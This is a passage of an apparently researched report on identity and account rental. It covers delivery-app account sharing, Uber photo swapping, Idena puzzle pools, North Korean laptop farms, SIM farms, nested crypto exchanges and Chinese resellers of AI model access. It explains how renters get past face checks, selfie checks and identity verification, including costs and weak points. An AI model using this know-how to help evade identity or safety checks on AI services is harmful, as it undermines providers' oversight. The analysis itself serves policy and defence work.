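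Registration separates lawful substitutes from everyone else, but it works only if the platform also detects when an unregistered person is riding. By June 2025 ministers still saw abuse through account sharing. According to the Home Office's *Delivery firms to bolster rider security checks to stop illegal working*, the companies then agreed to use more facial checks and fraud detection within 90 days. Just Eat moved from monthly to daily facial checks. A renter who could previously work for weeks without the lender would now need the lender every day to pass the check.

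In July 2025 the Home Office also agreed to tell the companies where it houses asylum seekers, most of whom are not allowed to work, so that the companies could look for accounts that were repeatedly active nearby. Moss (2025), in *Home Office agrees deal with food couriers to combat illegal working*, quotes Emma Brooksbank, an immigration lawyer at Freeths, who expected riders to get around this easily. She is probably right about riders who learn of the rule, since they can log in somewhere else. She proposed a face check each time a rider accepts a job, and fines for companies that facilitate illegal work.

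The government has since made the companies liable. The Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 extends right-to-work checks to gig workers, individual subcontractors and online services that match workers with customers. According to *Changes In Right to Work Digital Identity Checks for Gig Platforms*, a guide from ComplyCube, which sells identity checks, the rules took effect on 1 October 2026. Penalties run up to £45,000 per worker for a first breach and £60,000 for repeat breaches. At £45,000 each, a platform with 1,000 riders working illegally could in principle owe £45 million, so it now has a strong reason to look for them.

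ComplyCube adds that registered substitutes need their own right-to-work check and that Home Office guidance recommends at least one identity check per shift or every 24 hours, which is less than Brooksbank wanted. A check at a predictable time would catch a lender who lives in another city, but not one who shares a flat with the renter and can look into the phone before work.

### Did illegal working fall?

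ComplyCube also attributes to the Home Office a May 2026 finding that better checks had increased confidence that the right people were using the accounts. The source is probably *Undocumented Workers* (Home Office, 2026), an answer that Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, gave Parliament on 21 May. Hanson said the companies had increased the "quantity and sophistication" of their checks and now carried them out daily. He said the checks were meant to ensure that only account holders and registered substitutes could work, but gave no figures on whether they had achieved this. He had been asked how many random checks officers made each month, and replied that enforcement was targeted rather than random.

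The figures for removed accounts are almost as vague. In June 2025 the Home Office said that the platforms had taken action on "thousands of accounts", and Moss reports that checks had led the companies to remove thousands of people. Even an exact count would be hard to interpret, because a renter who loses one account may rent another, much as merchants registered new accounts after Twitter's sweep.

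Arrest figures are more precise, but they don't show whether illegal working fell. The Home Office's *Hundreds arrested in illegal delivery rider shut down* (2025) reports 1,780 people stopped and 280 arrests in a week of July 2025, or about 16%. This rate isn't comparable with the 42% from 2023, which counts people found working illegally rather than arrests. The 2025 operation was also national and did not target delivery riders alone, and officers again chose the hotspots. The Home Office's *Illegal delivery riders face removal following enforcement blitz* reports 171 arrests of riders in another week of action that autumn, but we can't calculate a rate without the number of riders stopped.

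Enforcement also changes where riders go. The University of Birmingham's *Crackdown on ‘illegal work’* reports that raids in the city's postcode area rose by 79% from one nine-month period to the next, and that places where riders used to gather have emptied. If riders without permission to work avoid those places, they could make up a smaller share of the riders stopped there even if their total number stayed the same.

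Across all sectors, arrests for illegal working rose by 51% in the 11 months to May 2025, but enforcement visits rose by 48%. Arrests per visit therefore rose by only about 2%, so most of the increase in arrests came from officers making more visits.

We therefore don't know whether illegal working on delivery apps fell. Daily face checks probably had some effect on lenders who lived far away, but nobody outside the companies knows how many of those lenders there were. The new law is also too recent to judge. On 30 November, two months after the rules took effect, Business Quarter's *Delivery firms face expanded employment compliance scrutiny* (2026) reported that parcel companies were facing closer scrutiny.

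The platforms could produce a much better estimate than the police. If they made unannounced face checks on a random sample of shifts, the failure rate, corrected for software errors, would show how often the wrong person was working. A falling failure rate would be good evidence that absent lenders were leaving. The checks would still miss anyone who passes and then hands over the phone.

### Uber drivers on other people's accounts

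The risk from a shared account is more obvious when the worker drives passengers. In November 2019 Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the city's minicab companies, refused to give Uber a new licence. According to TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019), a change to Uber's systems had let unauthorised drivers put their own photographs on other drivers' accounts. They then picked up passengers as if they were the booked driver on at least 14,000 trips. All of those trips were uninsured, and some of the drivers had no licence.

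Before this flaw, passengers could re-verify Uber drivers, at no cost to Uber, by comparing them with the photograph in the app. Once an impostor's own photograph was on the account, even a careful passenger would have found that everything matched. An AI company doesn't have even this check, because nobody else sees who is at the keyboard.

Very few drivers made the 14,000 trips. The Conversation put the number at 43, in late 2018 and early 2019, while Engadget reported that Uber's barrister told the court that only 24 had exploited the photograph flaw. Neither source explains the difference. The trips average about 330 per driver if there were 43 drivers and 580 if there were 24, so these drivers worked on the accounts regularly. The trip count does not show how many drivers were borrowing accounts in other ways.

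Uber (2020) responded in April that year by announcing that it would regularly ask drivers across Britain for a real-time selfie, to check that nobody else was using their accounts. In September a magistrate gave the company its licence back. The Independent's *Uber to continue operating in London after winning court appeal* reports that Uber did not seriously dispute TfL's facts, and that the judge found it fit to operate "despite historical failings". According to Just Auto, he also thought that Uber seemed to be at the forefront of tackling an industry-wide problem.

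The selfie checks therefore began before Uber returned to good standing, but the ruling does not measure how well they worked. No one has published a figure for the period after April 2020 to compare with TfL's 14,000 trips. Regular selfies address this trick, provided Uber compares them with the verified driver's photograph rather than one an impostor has uploaded.

The checks also harmed some drivers. ITV News' *Uber drivers claim they were fired after company's identification software failed* (2021) reports that Uber dismissed Imran Raja after its software failed to recognise him. Uber informed TfL, which revoked his minicab licence. Uber reviewed the case and reactivated his account a month after dismissing him, but he couldn't work until TfL restored the licence two months later. The drivers' union ADCU identified seven cases in which drivers lost their jobs and TfL acted against their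 licences because of failed identity checks. IAPP's *Former Uber driver takes legal action over facial-recognition software* reports another union's claim that the software's mistakes had affected at least 35 drivers besides one who was suing. Uber strongly denied this and said that drivers could choose to have at least two people review their photographs instead.

More frequent checks increase this risk. If a check wrongly rejects an honest person once in 1,000 attempts, someone who faces it monthly has about a 1% chance of at least one wrong rejection in a year, while someone who faces it on 250 working days has a 22% chance. These figures assume that everyone is equally likely to be wrongly rejected, but a person whose face the software reads badly may fail repeatedly. A company can reduce the harm by allowing retries or human review, but both cost money, and allowing many retries also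 helps impostors.

### Idena's simultaneous puzzles

Idena imposed much stricter re-verification. It is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together without a central owner, and was designed to give each person exactly one account, with one vote and one share of the rewards. It launched in August 2019 and peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) studied the period between those dates in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*.

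Every one to three weeks, all members had to log in at once and solve six puzzles within two minutes. Each puzzle used a set of pictures that told a story in one order and made no sense in another. Bots could not pass at the time, although Ohlhaver and colleagues expected that later AI models might. Because everyone took the test simultaneously, one person could not easily hold many accounts, though a few quick people managed two and, very rarely, three. Anyone who kept missing or failing the sessions eventually lost the account.

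Idena also defended against account sales by locking 20% of each account's rewards as a stake. Anyone with the account's private key could withdraw the stake, which destroyed the account. A seller who kept a copy of the key could therefore take the buyer's money and then the stake. The stake grew with the account's age, so older accounts were riskier to buy. Much like the proofs that Kelkar and colleagues proposed, this defence relies on distrust between lender and renter. Ohlhaver and colleagues found that it undermined account sales throughout the period they studied.

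Operators responded by buying people's time instead. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who solved the puzzles, or found others to do so, for pay in local currency. Modified versions of Idena's software let participants attend the sessions without seeing the private keys to their accounts. Without the keys they couldn't withdraw the stake, so the defence against account sales did little to hinder these operators.

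At first nobody could tell how common this was, because each pooled account ran its own computer and looked independent. In March 2021 Idena therefore let accounts join pools openly. An open pool received only one vote, but it could save money by running one computer for all its members. Over the following year, the share of accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%, and pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network to 61%.

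Ohlhaver and colleagues then examined by hand all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. They looked for signs that an outsider held the members' keys, such as many accounts making the same transaction at the same moment, or members handing over rewards they had earned before joining. With minor exceptions, all 31 pools showed every sign. Transfers between pools suggested that some shared an operator, which reduced the 31 pools to 23 entities. In May 2022 these entities controlled about 40% of all accounts and 48% of the rewards. The largest three had 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards.

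It is less certain that everyone in those pools was a paid participant who did not understand the arrangement. The ledger records transfers, but not who sat at the screen or what they earned. Some people might have willingly handed over their keys to avoid managing them. Ohlhaver and colleagues think this unlikely because nobody advertised such a service and hardly any members complained of being cheated. That is fairly weak evidence, since satisfied customers would not complain either. The firmest figure is about 14% of accounts, which belonged to the Russian operator and an Indonesian one, who both said they paid people to attend. The 40% is a plausible inference from the transactions. The total could be higher, because the study did not examine 84 mid-sized pools that held another 21.5% of accounts.

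Two of the three authors hold Idena's tokens, and one of them, Nikulin, founded the network. They had little to gain from exaggerating its failure, except perhaps a justification for the redesign that followed.

The pools grew because operators could profit from hiring people. A session took about 15 minutes including preparation, and the median reward was $14 per account, though it sometimes fell below $2. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate median wages at $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia. At those rates, an operator could pay someone about 55 cents for a session in Russia or 18 cents in Indonesia and keep the rest of the reward. The study has no direct data on what operators paid, and some may have paid more so that people would come back.

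In December 2020, Idena began using warnings on the puzzle pages to tell participants what their accounts were worth, but the pools kept growing. Some participants may not have been able to read the warnings, and others may not have cared. A few took back their accounts, and at least one operator then complained of theft.

Two of the three largest networks collapsed only after Idena changed how it distributed rewards. The timing is consistent with the networks being businesses that closed when they stopped making money, although the study does not establish the cause.

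### What it costs a lender to turn up

Re-verification adds a term to the lending condition. A lender who must attend repeated checks will accept if

rent > (chance of detection × penalty) + value of the access lost + (number of checks × cost of attending one).

The last term is a wage if someone pays the lender to attend. If the lender can't attend at all, the term is effectively infinite, and the account fails at the next check. The table uses Ohlhaver and colleagues' wage estimates and assumes each check takes 15 minutes. The last row is for a lender who must wait eight hours a day because the check could come at any time.

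| Checks | Yearly cost at the Indonesian wage | Yearly cost at the Russian wage |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | $2 | $7 |
| Weekly | $9 | $28 |
| Daily, at a known time | $66 | $199 |
| Unpredictable, lender on call every day | $2,100 | $6,400 |

Just Eat's move from monthly to daily checks would multiply the cost of attending them by about 30, but the cost would still be low for a lender in a poor country. Making the checks unpredictable would multiply it by about 30 again. The figures in the last row are upper limits, because a lender can do other things while waiting and could be on call for accounts at several companies.

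A face check should be harder to get around than Idena's puzzles in one respect, because it requires the same person every time. Idena tested only whether some person was present, so an operator could replace a participant who quit or asked for more money. Once a renter depends on a face-checked account, its lender can threaten not to turn up, and may well demand a higher rent.

Even if face checks turn out to have greatly reduced illegal working on delivery apps, they would probably achieve less on an AI service. A courier's phone is out on the road, so a lender who must pass checks at random moments has to travel with the renter, and might as well make the deliveries. The lender of an AI account could answer a check from another continent while the renter carries on working.

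Repeated checks would still be a serious nuisance to a bulk user. A distiller with 25,000 accounts and a daily check on each would pay between $4,500 and $14,000 a day in wages alone. Organising the people would probably be harder than paying them, since Idena's largest known operators had only around 1,400 accounts each. Someone who wants access for one afternoon needs the lender to attend one check at most, and none if the session ends before the next check is due.

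## Court files, investigations and interviews

Platform records can show that the wrong person is using an account, but not how that person met the lender, what the two agreed, or how risky each thought it was. Prosecutors, journalists and academic interviewers have recorded some of this, usually for a handful of people at a time. Court files describe operations that failed, and interviews reach only people willing to talk, so these sources are a poor guide to how common identity rental is, though a much better one to how it works.

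### North Korean workers under American names

US and UN sanctions cut North Korea off from the American market, so it has programmers, many of them in China and Russia, take remote jobs at Western companies under other people's names. These schemes earned nearly $800 million in 2024, according to a US Treasury figure cited by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) estimates that the North Korean government receives 85–90% of the revenue. These schemes are the closest precedent for a state using rented identities to get past identity checks on AI.

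A company that hires a remote worker usually wants to know who the applicant is and whether they are in the country, so it checks documents, holds a video interview and posts a laptop to the worker's home address. To get a job at an American company, a North Korean in China therefore needs to use an American's name and home. A paid helper keeps the laptop running there while the worker controls it from abroad, so the employer sees an ordinary American internet connection. Investigators call a house full of these computers a laptop farm.

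Christina Chapman ran one of the largest known laptop farms from her home in Arizona. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that she helped North Korean IT workers get jobs at 309 US companies, including an aerospace manufacturer and a major television network, under the identities of 68 Americans. The scheme brought in more than $17 million, an average of about $55,000 per company. *US Resident Sentenced for Leading $17M North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme* (Apostol, 2025) reports that it ran from October 2020 to October 2023. When agents searched the house that October, they seized more than 90 laptops, with notes matching each one to a company and an identity. A judge sentenced Chapman to 102 months in prison.

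A similar operation in New Jersey ran from about 2021 until October 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, it used more than 80 stolen identities to get remote IT jobs at over 100 companies and earned North Korea more than $5 million. Kejia Wang managed at least five other people, who hosted hundreds of computers in their homes. One worker copied export-controlled technical data from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

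The workers could also buy or rent identities for use on freelance job platforms through a website run by Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* reports that he managed as many as 871 identities and paid people in three states to host computers. The Justice Department seized the website in May 2024, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced Didenko to five years in prison.

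One of Didenko's customers was unhappy with the service at a laptop farm in Virginia and had Didenko send the computer to Chapman's instead, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian Pleads Guilty in DC in Laptop Farm Scheme*. The workers could evidently choose between laptop farms.

It is often unclear whether the owners of these identities agreed to their use. The Justice Department's headline claim is that Didenko sold stolen identities, but its account of the plea also calls them "borrowed", and the IRS uses both words for the identities in Chapman's case. Some of the 871 people may therefore have lent their identities, but nobody has published a breakdown.

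### Americans who lent their own names

In other cases the lender is known. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* describes three men who let overseas workers use their names to apply for jobs and to open bank accounts for the wages. The men also received the work laptops. One of them, Alexander Travis, was a serving soldier. The arrangement got the workers through video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. The lenders presumably supplied their own urine and fingerprints, and a fingerprint check can't catch an impostor if the real person turns up for it.

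Minh Vong, a nail salon worker in Maryland with no degree and no experience in software, got jobs as a software developer at at least 13 companies between 2021 and 2024. For one job, he showed the chief executive his real driving licence and passport on a video call, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*. The company put him on a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration, which approved him for a card giving access to government buildings and systems, and a man in China then did the work.

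John Kurrle, a 62-year-old defence contractor, lent out his name and his top secret security clearance. Kapko (2026), in *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme*, reports that the people who rented his identity sent at least 88 applications and received nine job offers, with salaries of $120,000 to $190,000. They earned very little from these jobs. The longest lasted about three weeks and paid $4,800. Another, on a generative AI project for part of the US military, paid almost $2,200 for 32 hours of onboarding before the company ended the job.

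| Defendants | Whose identities | Companies | Money earned | Helpers' known pay | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 68 other people's | 309 in the US | Over $17 million | $176,850 | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | Over 80 other people's | Over 100 | Over $5 million | Nearly $700,000 among six people | 108 and 92 months |
| Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay | Their own | Not stated | About $1.28 million | $51,397, $4,500 and $3,450 | 12 months for Travis |
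| Vong | His own | At least 13 | Over $970,000 | Not stated | 15 months |
| Kurrle | His own and one other person's | Nine job offers | About $7,000 | Not stated | Sentencing due in January 2027 |

The helpers do not seem to have charged a standard rate. Chapman charged $176,850, according to Fortune (2025), or about 1% of what the scheme brought in. The six helpers in the New Jersey case received the equivalent of about 14% of North Korea's takings.

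The pay of the three men who lent their own names varied even more. The court ordered Travis to forfeit $193,265, Jason Salazar $409,876 and Audricus Phagnasay $681,926. These amounts add up to almost exactly the total salaries employers paid, so each order probably covers everything earned under that man's name. If so, Travis kept about 27% of the money earned under his name, Salazar about 1% and Phagnasay about 0.5%.

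Lending his identity therefore left Phagnasay at least $678,000 worse off on paper. By the lending condition, a payment of $3,450 made lending worthwhile only if he thought the chance of such a penalty was below about 0.5%, or knew that he could never pay it. The bank mules that Florêncio and Herley describe also faced a penalty that grew with the renter's gain.

In theory, a broker should look for lenders with little to lose, and the FBI describes North Korean workers seeking out Americans under financial stress. Kurrle and Travis don't fit this pattern, since Kurrle had a security clearance to lose and Travis had an army career. Kurrle's identity was useful to the renters because his clearance qualified them for jobs that an ordinary identity would not. The more a check restricts access to trusted people, the more a renter gains by finding one who will lend their identity.

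### How the schemes came apart

Vong's employer had evidence against him months before noticing it. Gerut (2025) reports in *Nail salon employee pleads guilty after holding 13 remote IT jobs* that a senior developer took a screenshot of the man he interviewed, and the chief executive later took one of Vong holding his passport. The screenshots showed different people, but nobody compared them until the company had fired Vong, after a government clearance check suggested he might have another job. Until he was fired, a stand-in attended the daily video meetings under his name.

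In Kurrle's case, the military contractor held a video call to verify his right to work, noticed that the man on screen did not match Kurrle's age or appearance, and dismissed the worker before he did anything on the contract. Both cases suggest that comparing the worker with the verified person is a good way to catch a renter, if someone does it. The clearance check on Vong instead linked two uses of one identity, so it would have missed a renter who had taken only one job in Vong's name.

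According to the FBI, the workers now try to get around better detection and limit the damage from police action by paying Americans to appear on camera, attend meetings, give fingerprints and hand over professional networking accounts with years of real history. This supports Qian's report that better detection of computer-generated faces led brokers of AI accounts to recruit real people. The FBI has far more cases to draw on than Qian, although it does not publish a count.

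The workers have also spread their computers over more houses. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that federal agents raided more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and seized 187 laptops and other devices. That is fewer than five per home on average, compared with more than 90 at Chapman's. North Korea now has to find and pay many more helpers for the same number of laptops, but it loses far fewer of them when one home is raided.

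Some schemes last a long time before anyone stops them. In October 2026, prosecutors charged two Americans who had allegedly hosted laptops and helped with fake documents since 2019. *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, 2026) reported in August 2026 that even a federal agency had hired one of the workers.

The prosecutions cover only a small part of the trade. The cases in the table total about $24 million. The two Americans charged in October allegedly helped earn another $3 million, and two laptop hosts sentenced to 18 months each account for $1.2 million, according to CyberScoop's *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*. Together that is about $28 million over some seven years, less than 4% of the Treasury's figure for 2024 alone. Operators who don't appear in the court files are probably more careful than those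 who do, so the mistakes that exposed Vong and Kurrle may not be typical.

### Driver accounts in stolen names

American ride-hailing and delivery drivers have also rented accounts, but the sellers in the best-known prosecutions had opened them with stolen identities. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Nineteen Brazilian Nationals Charged in Nationwide Conspiracy to Open Fraudulent Driver Accounts* describes a ring based around Massachusetts that allegedly used more than 2,000 stolen identities. It rented or sold the accounts to drivers who might not have qualified for their own, collected the apps' referral bonuses, and used software to fake phone locations.

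The rideshare and delivery account fraud ring operated from about January 2019 to April 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Members got some of the identities from the dark web and others from customers to whom they had delivered orders, SFist (2022) reports. One member who went to trial received 70 months in prison and a $50,000 fine, according to the department's *Revere, Massachusetts Man Sentenced in Nationwide Rideshare and Delivery Account Fraud Scheme*. Another, who pleaded guilty, received 32 months.

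A separate group of five, led from San Diego, also stole identities from the apps' customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2022). Mahoning Matters reports that the group's leader drove thousands of times using stolen identities and supplied accounts to others.

The drivers in these cases were renters, but nobody had knowingly lent them an identity. Stealing identities was probably cheaper and less risky for the rings, since 2,000 willing lenders would each have wanted money and any of them could have gone to the police. But stolen identities have a serious weakness when the app requires a selfie that matches the photograph on the victim's licence, because the ring can't ask the victim for help, whereas a renter can ask a willing lender.

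### Couriers who rent from other couriers

Researchers writing in The Conversation got to know seven undocumented migrants who delivered food on rented accounts in one English city in 2021 and 2022. They also interviewed 25 documented account holders, three of whom rented their accounts to undocumented riders. The researchers do not claim that the group is representative, and three lenders are too few to show what lenders in general are like. But almost nobody else has asked lenders how they rent out their accounts.

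The lenders were usually couriers. Advertised rents ran from £55 to £100 a week, and the three lenders let people use their accounts for anywhere from a few hours to several weeks. One, whom the researchers call Sam, had been renting out accounts for three years and charged £70 a week, which would bring in £3,640 from a single account rented all year. He also acted as a broker, persuading friends and relatives to register on several apps so that he could rent out their accounts too.

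Sam said that when an app required a selfie, the renter messaged him, and he logged in, took the photograph and let the renter log back in. Daily checks like those Just Eat introduced in 2025 would not necessarily have stopped him, because at £70 a week he would still have earned £10 per selfie. They would have made his friends' and relatives' accounts more of a burden, since each owner would have had to be available every day.

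The renters accepted these terms because they had no legal way to get an account. Several had debts from the journey to Britain. They often worked 80 to 115 hours a week and typically kept £900 to £1,500 a month after paying for the account and equipment. That is roughly £1.80 to £4.30 an hour, when the minimum wage for most adults was £9.50. Renting an account at £70 a week cost about £300 a month, a large share of their earnings.

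The apps paid the wages into the lender's bank account, and the lender passed them on after deducting the rent. The lender was sure to get the rent, but the renter could lose everything earned since the last payment. Some renters described threats to withhold their pay or report them. A renter called Mario worried that a broker might suddenly give his account to someone who offered more. Several renters protected themselves by renting from more than one source, often through relatives or people they had known before coming to Britain.

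In the model, this much distrust could have closed the market, but the couriers kept renting because they otherwise could not work at all. A renter with other options would put up with much less.

North Korean workers' wages also go to the lender first. Vong, for example, received the pay and sent portions of it abroad. The workers can't sue a lender who keeps the money, but they are in a much stronger position than an undocumented courier. The FBI has seen them threaten violence to demand payments. According to Greig, they have also hired people to intimidate laptop farm hosts at their homes, so someone who lends an identity for easy money may find it hard to stop.

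### A raid on a SIM farm

In October 2025, police in several European countries shut down a business that supplied phone numbers in bulk. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports seven arrests and more than 3,000 victims of fraud. Police seized about 1,200 SIM boxes (devices that operate many SIM cards at once) and 40,000 active cards, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down SIM farm network that scammed thousands of victims*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Criminal SIM Card Supply Network Busted by Europol* reports that they also found hundreds of thousands of other cards. The numbers were registered to people in more than 80 countries.

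Customers had used the service to create more than 49 million fake accounts, according to ThaiCERT's *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide* (2025). That is over 1,200 accounts for each active card. Even if the business had used half a million cards over its lifetime, each would have verified about 100 accounts. The raid therefore confirms what Dek said about sellers using one card for many platforms. It also means a fairly small number of registered owners, whether lenders, victims or invented people, could support a very large number of accounts.

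Anthropic's limit of three accounts per phone number would greatly reduce the number of accounts each card could verify. But 40,000 numbers could still verify 120,000 Claude accounts if Anthropic accepted every number. That is five times as many accounts as Anthropic found in the distillation campaigns of February 2026.

Police linked the network to about 3,200 fraud cases in Austria and Latvia, with losses of around €4.5 million, according to Security Affairs' *SIMCARTEL operation*. That is about one known case for every 15,000 accounts. The count leaves out most countries, so the true rate of harm was surely higher, but many of the accounts may have been used for nothing more harmful than inflating follower counts.

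The Cambridge index was still recording prices after the raid. If the price of codes rose in the weeks after 10 October, particularly in countries where this supplier had many numbers, that would be good evidence that the seizure hurt the wider market and not just one seller.

### One verified account, many customers

A SIM farm has to create a separate account for each customer, whereas an intermediary with a business account can let all its customers share that account.

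ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, followed a case of this kind in crypto. In 2022 a Dutch man lost about $1.5 million to a fake investment adviser. Analysts traced the money to a wallet at a large exchange that said it complied with anti-money-laundering rules, but they could not see who owned the wallet. The man's lawyer, Marius Hupkes, went to court to identify the owner. In November 2023, about a year after taking the case, Hupkes learned that it was another crypto exchange, registered in St Vincent and the Grenadines.

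Investigators use the term "nested exchange" for a company that opens a corporate account with a larger one, called the host, and uses that account to trade for its own customers. When a customer places an order, the nested exchange passes it to the host, which sees a trade by its corporate client. The host can check that client's registration and directors thoroughly and still learn nothing about the person who placed the order, so only the nested exchange can check its customers.

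ICIJ found it had sometimes done this very badly. One customer's address placed a Geneva street in Tirana, and another gave a town that does not exist. At least 18 others supplied little more than a post office box or the name of a city or village. After a further court order, the nested exchange began giving Hupkes customers' names within hours, and eventually named 29. By then their accounts were empty. Hupkes believes they were mules, and a French woman whose name appeared on one account told reporters she had been the victim of an earlier crypto scam.

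Nesting is legal. The nested exchange's co-founder rejects that label, compares the company to a broker, and says its checks are as good as other exchanges'. He also argues that with so many transactions, a few will inevitably be risky.

Nearly $10 billion in bitcoin passed through the wallet between February 2022 and July 2025. According to complaints and police reports that ICIJ reviewed, suspected fraudsters took almost $6.5 million from dozens of people and moved some of it through the wallet. Even the full $6.5 million would be less than 0.07% of the total flow. If the real losses were a hundred times larger, over 90% of the money would still have come from other sources. A host watching the account as a whole would therefore find it very hard to pick out the thieves.

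This is also a reason for the host to demand information about its client's customers, but it had little incentive to do so because host exchanges can collect fees on nested trades. ICIJ found that this host kept the client even though it knew that police and investors were asking about its wallets. The firms in *Global Shell Games* were similarly less likely to ask for certified documents when the customer offered to pay extra.

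A proxy service that resells AI models works in much the same way. An investigator could in principle trace a harmful request through the service's records, as Hupkes did with the nested exchange. But he needed two court orders and more than a year, even though the exchange was a registered company with a lawyer. If a reseller kept no records or disappeared, an investigator could not trace the request this way.

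### Iris registrations for under $30

The Worldcoin project scans people's irises and gives each person a single digital ID to prove that they are a unique human being. Journalists reported in 2023 that brokers were reselling the registrations of people in Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30 each. Although an iris is harder to copy or share than almost any other identifier, the scan took place only once, and afterwards the ID was in a phone app that somebody else could control.

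The price was a few hundred times what a text-message code for Facebook costs, so the scan made accounts more expensive. A bulk user could still afford it. At $30 each, 25,000 registrations would cost $750,000. The people who had their eyes scanned must have received less than the resale price, since the broker took a share.

It is hard to know whether people who sold their Worldcoin registrations understood what they were selling. Worldcoin designed the system to give each person one registration, so sellers gave up their own place in it. In 2023 a registration probably did not seem worth much. A labourer who had never used the service would have had little reason to turn down a few dollars for one, and might have learned only later that they could not register again.

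### What lenders knew and who paid

The Americans who lent their names to North Korean workers must have known they were deceiving an employer. Vong claimed a degree and 16 years' experience that he did not have. They may have known much less about the renter. According to Gerut, Vong told an FBI agent that a man had approached him through a mobile phone game and said he could make money "legally". But the Justice Department says Vong knew the man was in China, next to North Korea. Chapman claimed not to know that a sanctioned country was involved, according to Fortune (2025), and Kurrle says the same about North Korea.

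Defendants have a reason to say this, but it could well be true. The FBI reports that the workers often pose as Chinese nationals who need a temporary presence in the United States, or as Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. A lender who believes such a story will expect, at worst, trouble with an employer. Raising the penalty for helping a hostile state does little to deter someone who thinks they are helping a refugee. A penalty for lending to anyone avoids this problem, but it also punishes people who lend to a friend.

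Vong's arrangement and Chapman's each lasted about three years, whereas most of the bank mules Krebs interviewed handled a single transfer. Unlike a robbed bank customer, an employer who receives competent code has no reason to complain, and neither does an AI company whose customer pays on time.

Many of the people harmed had no part in the arrangement. Employers in the New Jersey case incurred at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other costs. Mahoning Matters reports that ride-hailing companies issued tax forms to identity theft victims for income they had never earned. In Chapman's case, the tax and social security authorities received false reports of millions of dollars in income under real Americans' names. The people who lent their identities or accounts were also harmed, but mostly after the police had found them.

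Stricter checks can also harm innocent people. The FBI warns that aggressive measures against North Korean workers carry an unusually high risk of false alarms, which could lead companies to fire legitimate employees and reject qualified applicants. It also advises companies not to rely on lists of banned names, because some of the names belong to people whose identities the workers stole.

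## Direct observation of the market in AI accounts

There are published interviews with couriers in England, but none yet with people who lend AI accounts. The evidence on this trade comes from sellers' advertisements, tests of what they sell, and statements by AI companies. This evidence is fairly good on prices and quality, but poor on how many of the accounts depend on rented identities.

### Suppliers, operators and customers

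Qian (2026), a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes three layers of business behind China's transfer stations. Suppliers provide accounts, foreign phone numbers and payment cards. Operators run the servers, collect payment in yuan and rotate accounts before the AI company notices them. Customers include programmers, university staff and students, companies, and smaller resellers who buy wholesale.

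Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so it can survive losing a part. If Anthropic bans an operator's accounts, the suppliers can find others and the customers still want Claude. Qian writes that a replacement service can open within hours.

A transfer station looks to customers much like a legitimate router, a business that gives programmers one connection to many companies' models. A legitimate router has an agreement with the AI companies, while a transfer station hides where its access comes from. Most transfer stations also break Chinese law, which requires AI services to register. Qian thinks the Chinese government is not very motivated to stop people from using American models, although larger operators run a greater risk.

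Some parts of this account are better sourced than others. Anyone can check the prices, because public lists rank transfer stations by price and reliability. Qian's descriptions of the customers come from informal conversations. The most important claim for identity rental is that agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass ID checks, and it rests on informal conversations and desk research. A newsletter on Lawfare repeats this claim in very similar words but adds no evidence, so the claim still has only one source. The Worldcoin trade makes it plausible, but nobody has published a price, a count or an interview with a recruiter.

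We also don't know how big the market is. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites one occupant of a Beijing office building who says that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to American models. The building is in a district full of universities and technology companies. The Lawfare article by Dagher, Xiao and Feldman opens with six tenants who appear to be the same ones.

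User counts range from under a thousand to millions. Okta, which sells login and identity software, found two services that had accidentally exposed their user numbers, both below 1,000. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) describes another with more than 2 million users. On its busiest day, that service handled 18.7 billion tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure use. This is only about 9,300 tokens per user, less than a coding agent can use on a single task, so most of the 2 million were probably inactive or just trying it out.

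### Why the access is so cheap

Transfer stations usually charge one yuan, or about 14 cents, for tokens that officially cost a dollar, and Qian puts the general discount at 70–90%. A product that has to get past several checks illicitly would normally cost more than the official version. Chinese developers explain the low prices with an expression about getting three meals from one fish.

Operators profit partly by buying access for less than the official price. They collect sign-up credits on many accounts, resell other people's unused quota, exploit student and business discounts, and divide flat-rate subscriptions among several customers. A $200 monthly Claude subscription can provide much more than $200 worth of tokens at the pay-as-you-go price. Some operators also pay almost nothing by using accounts bought with stolen cards, but Qian could not establish how common this is.

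Okta found first-hand support for this explanation in the summer of 2026. One seller said on its website that it charged 5–15% of the official price and sent customers' requests through a pool of accounts with free cloud credits. At the time, Amazon offered new customers $100 in credits, and Google offered AI startups up to $350,000. The seller may have made this up to reassure customers that its low prices were not a trick, but Okta also thought the cheap access probably came from fraudulent registration.

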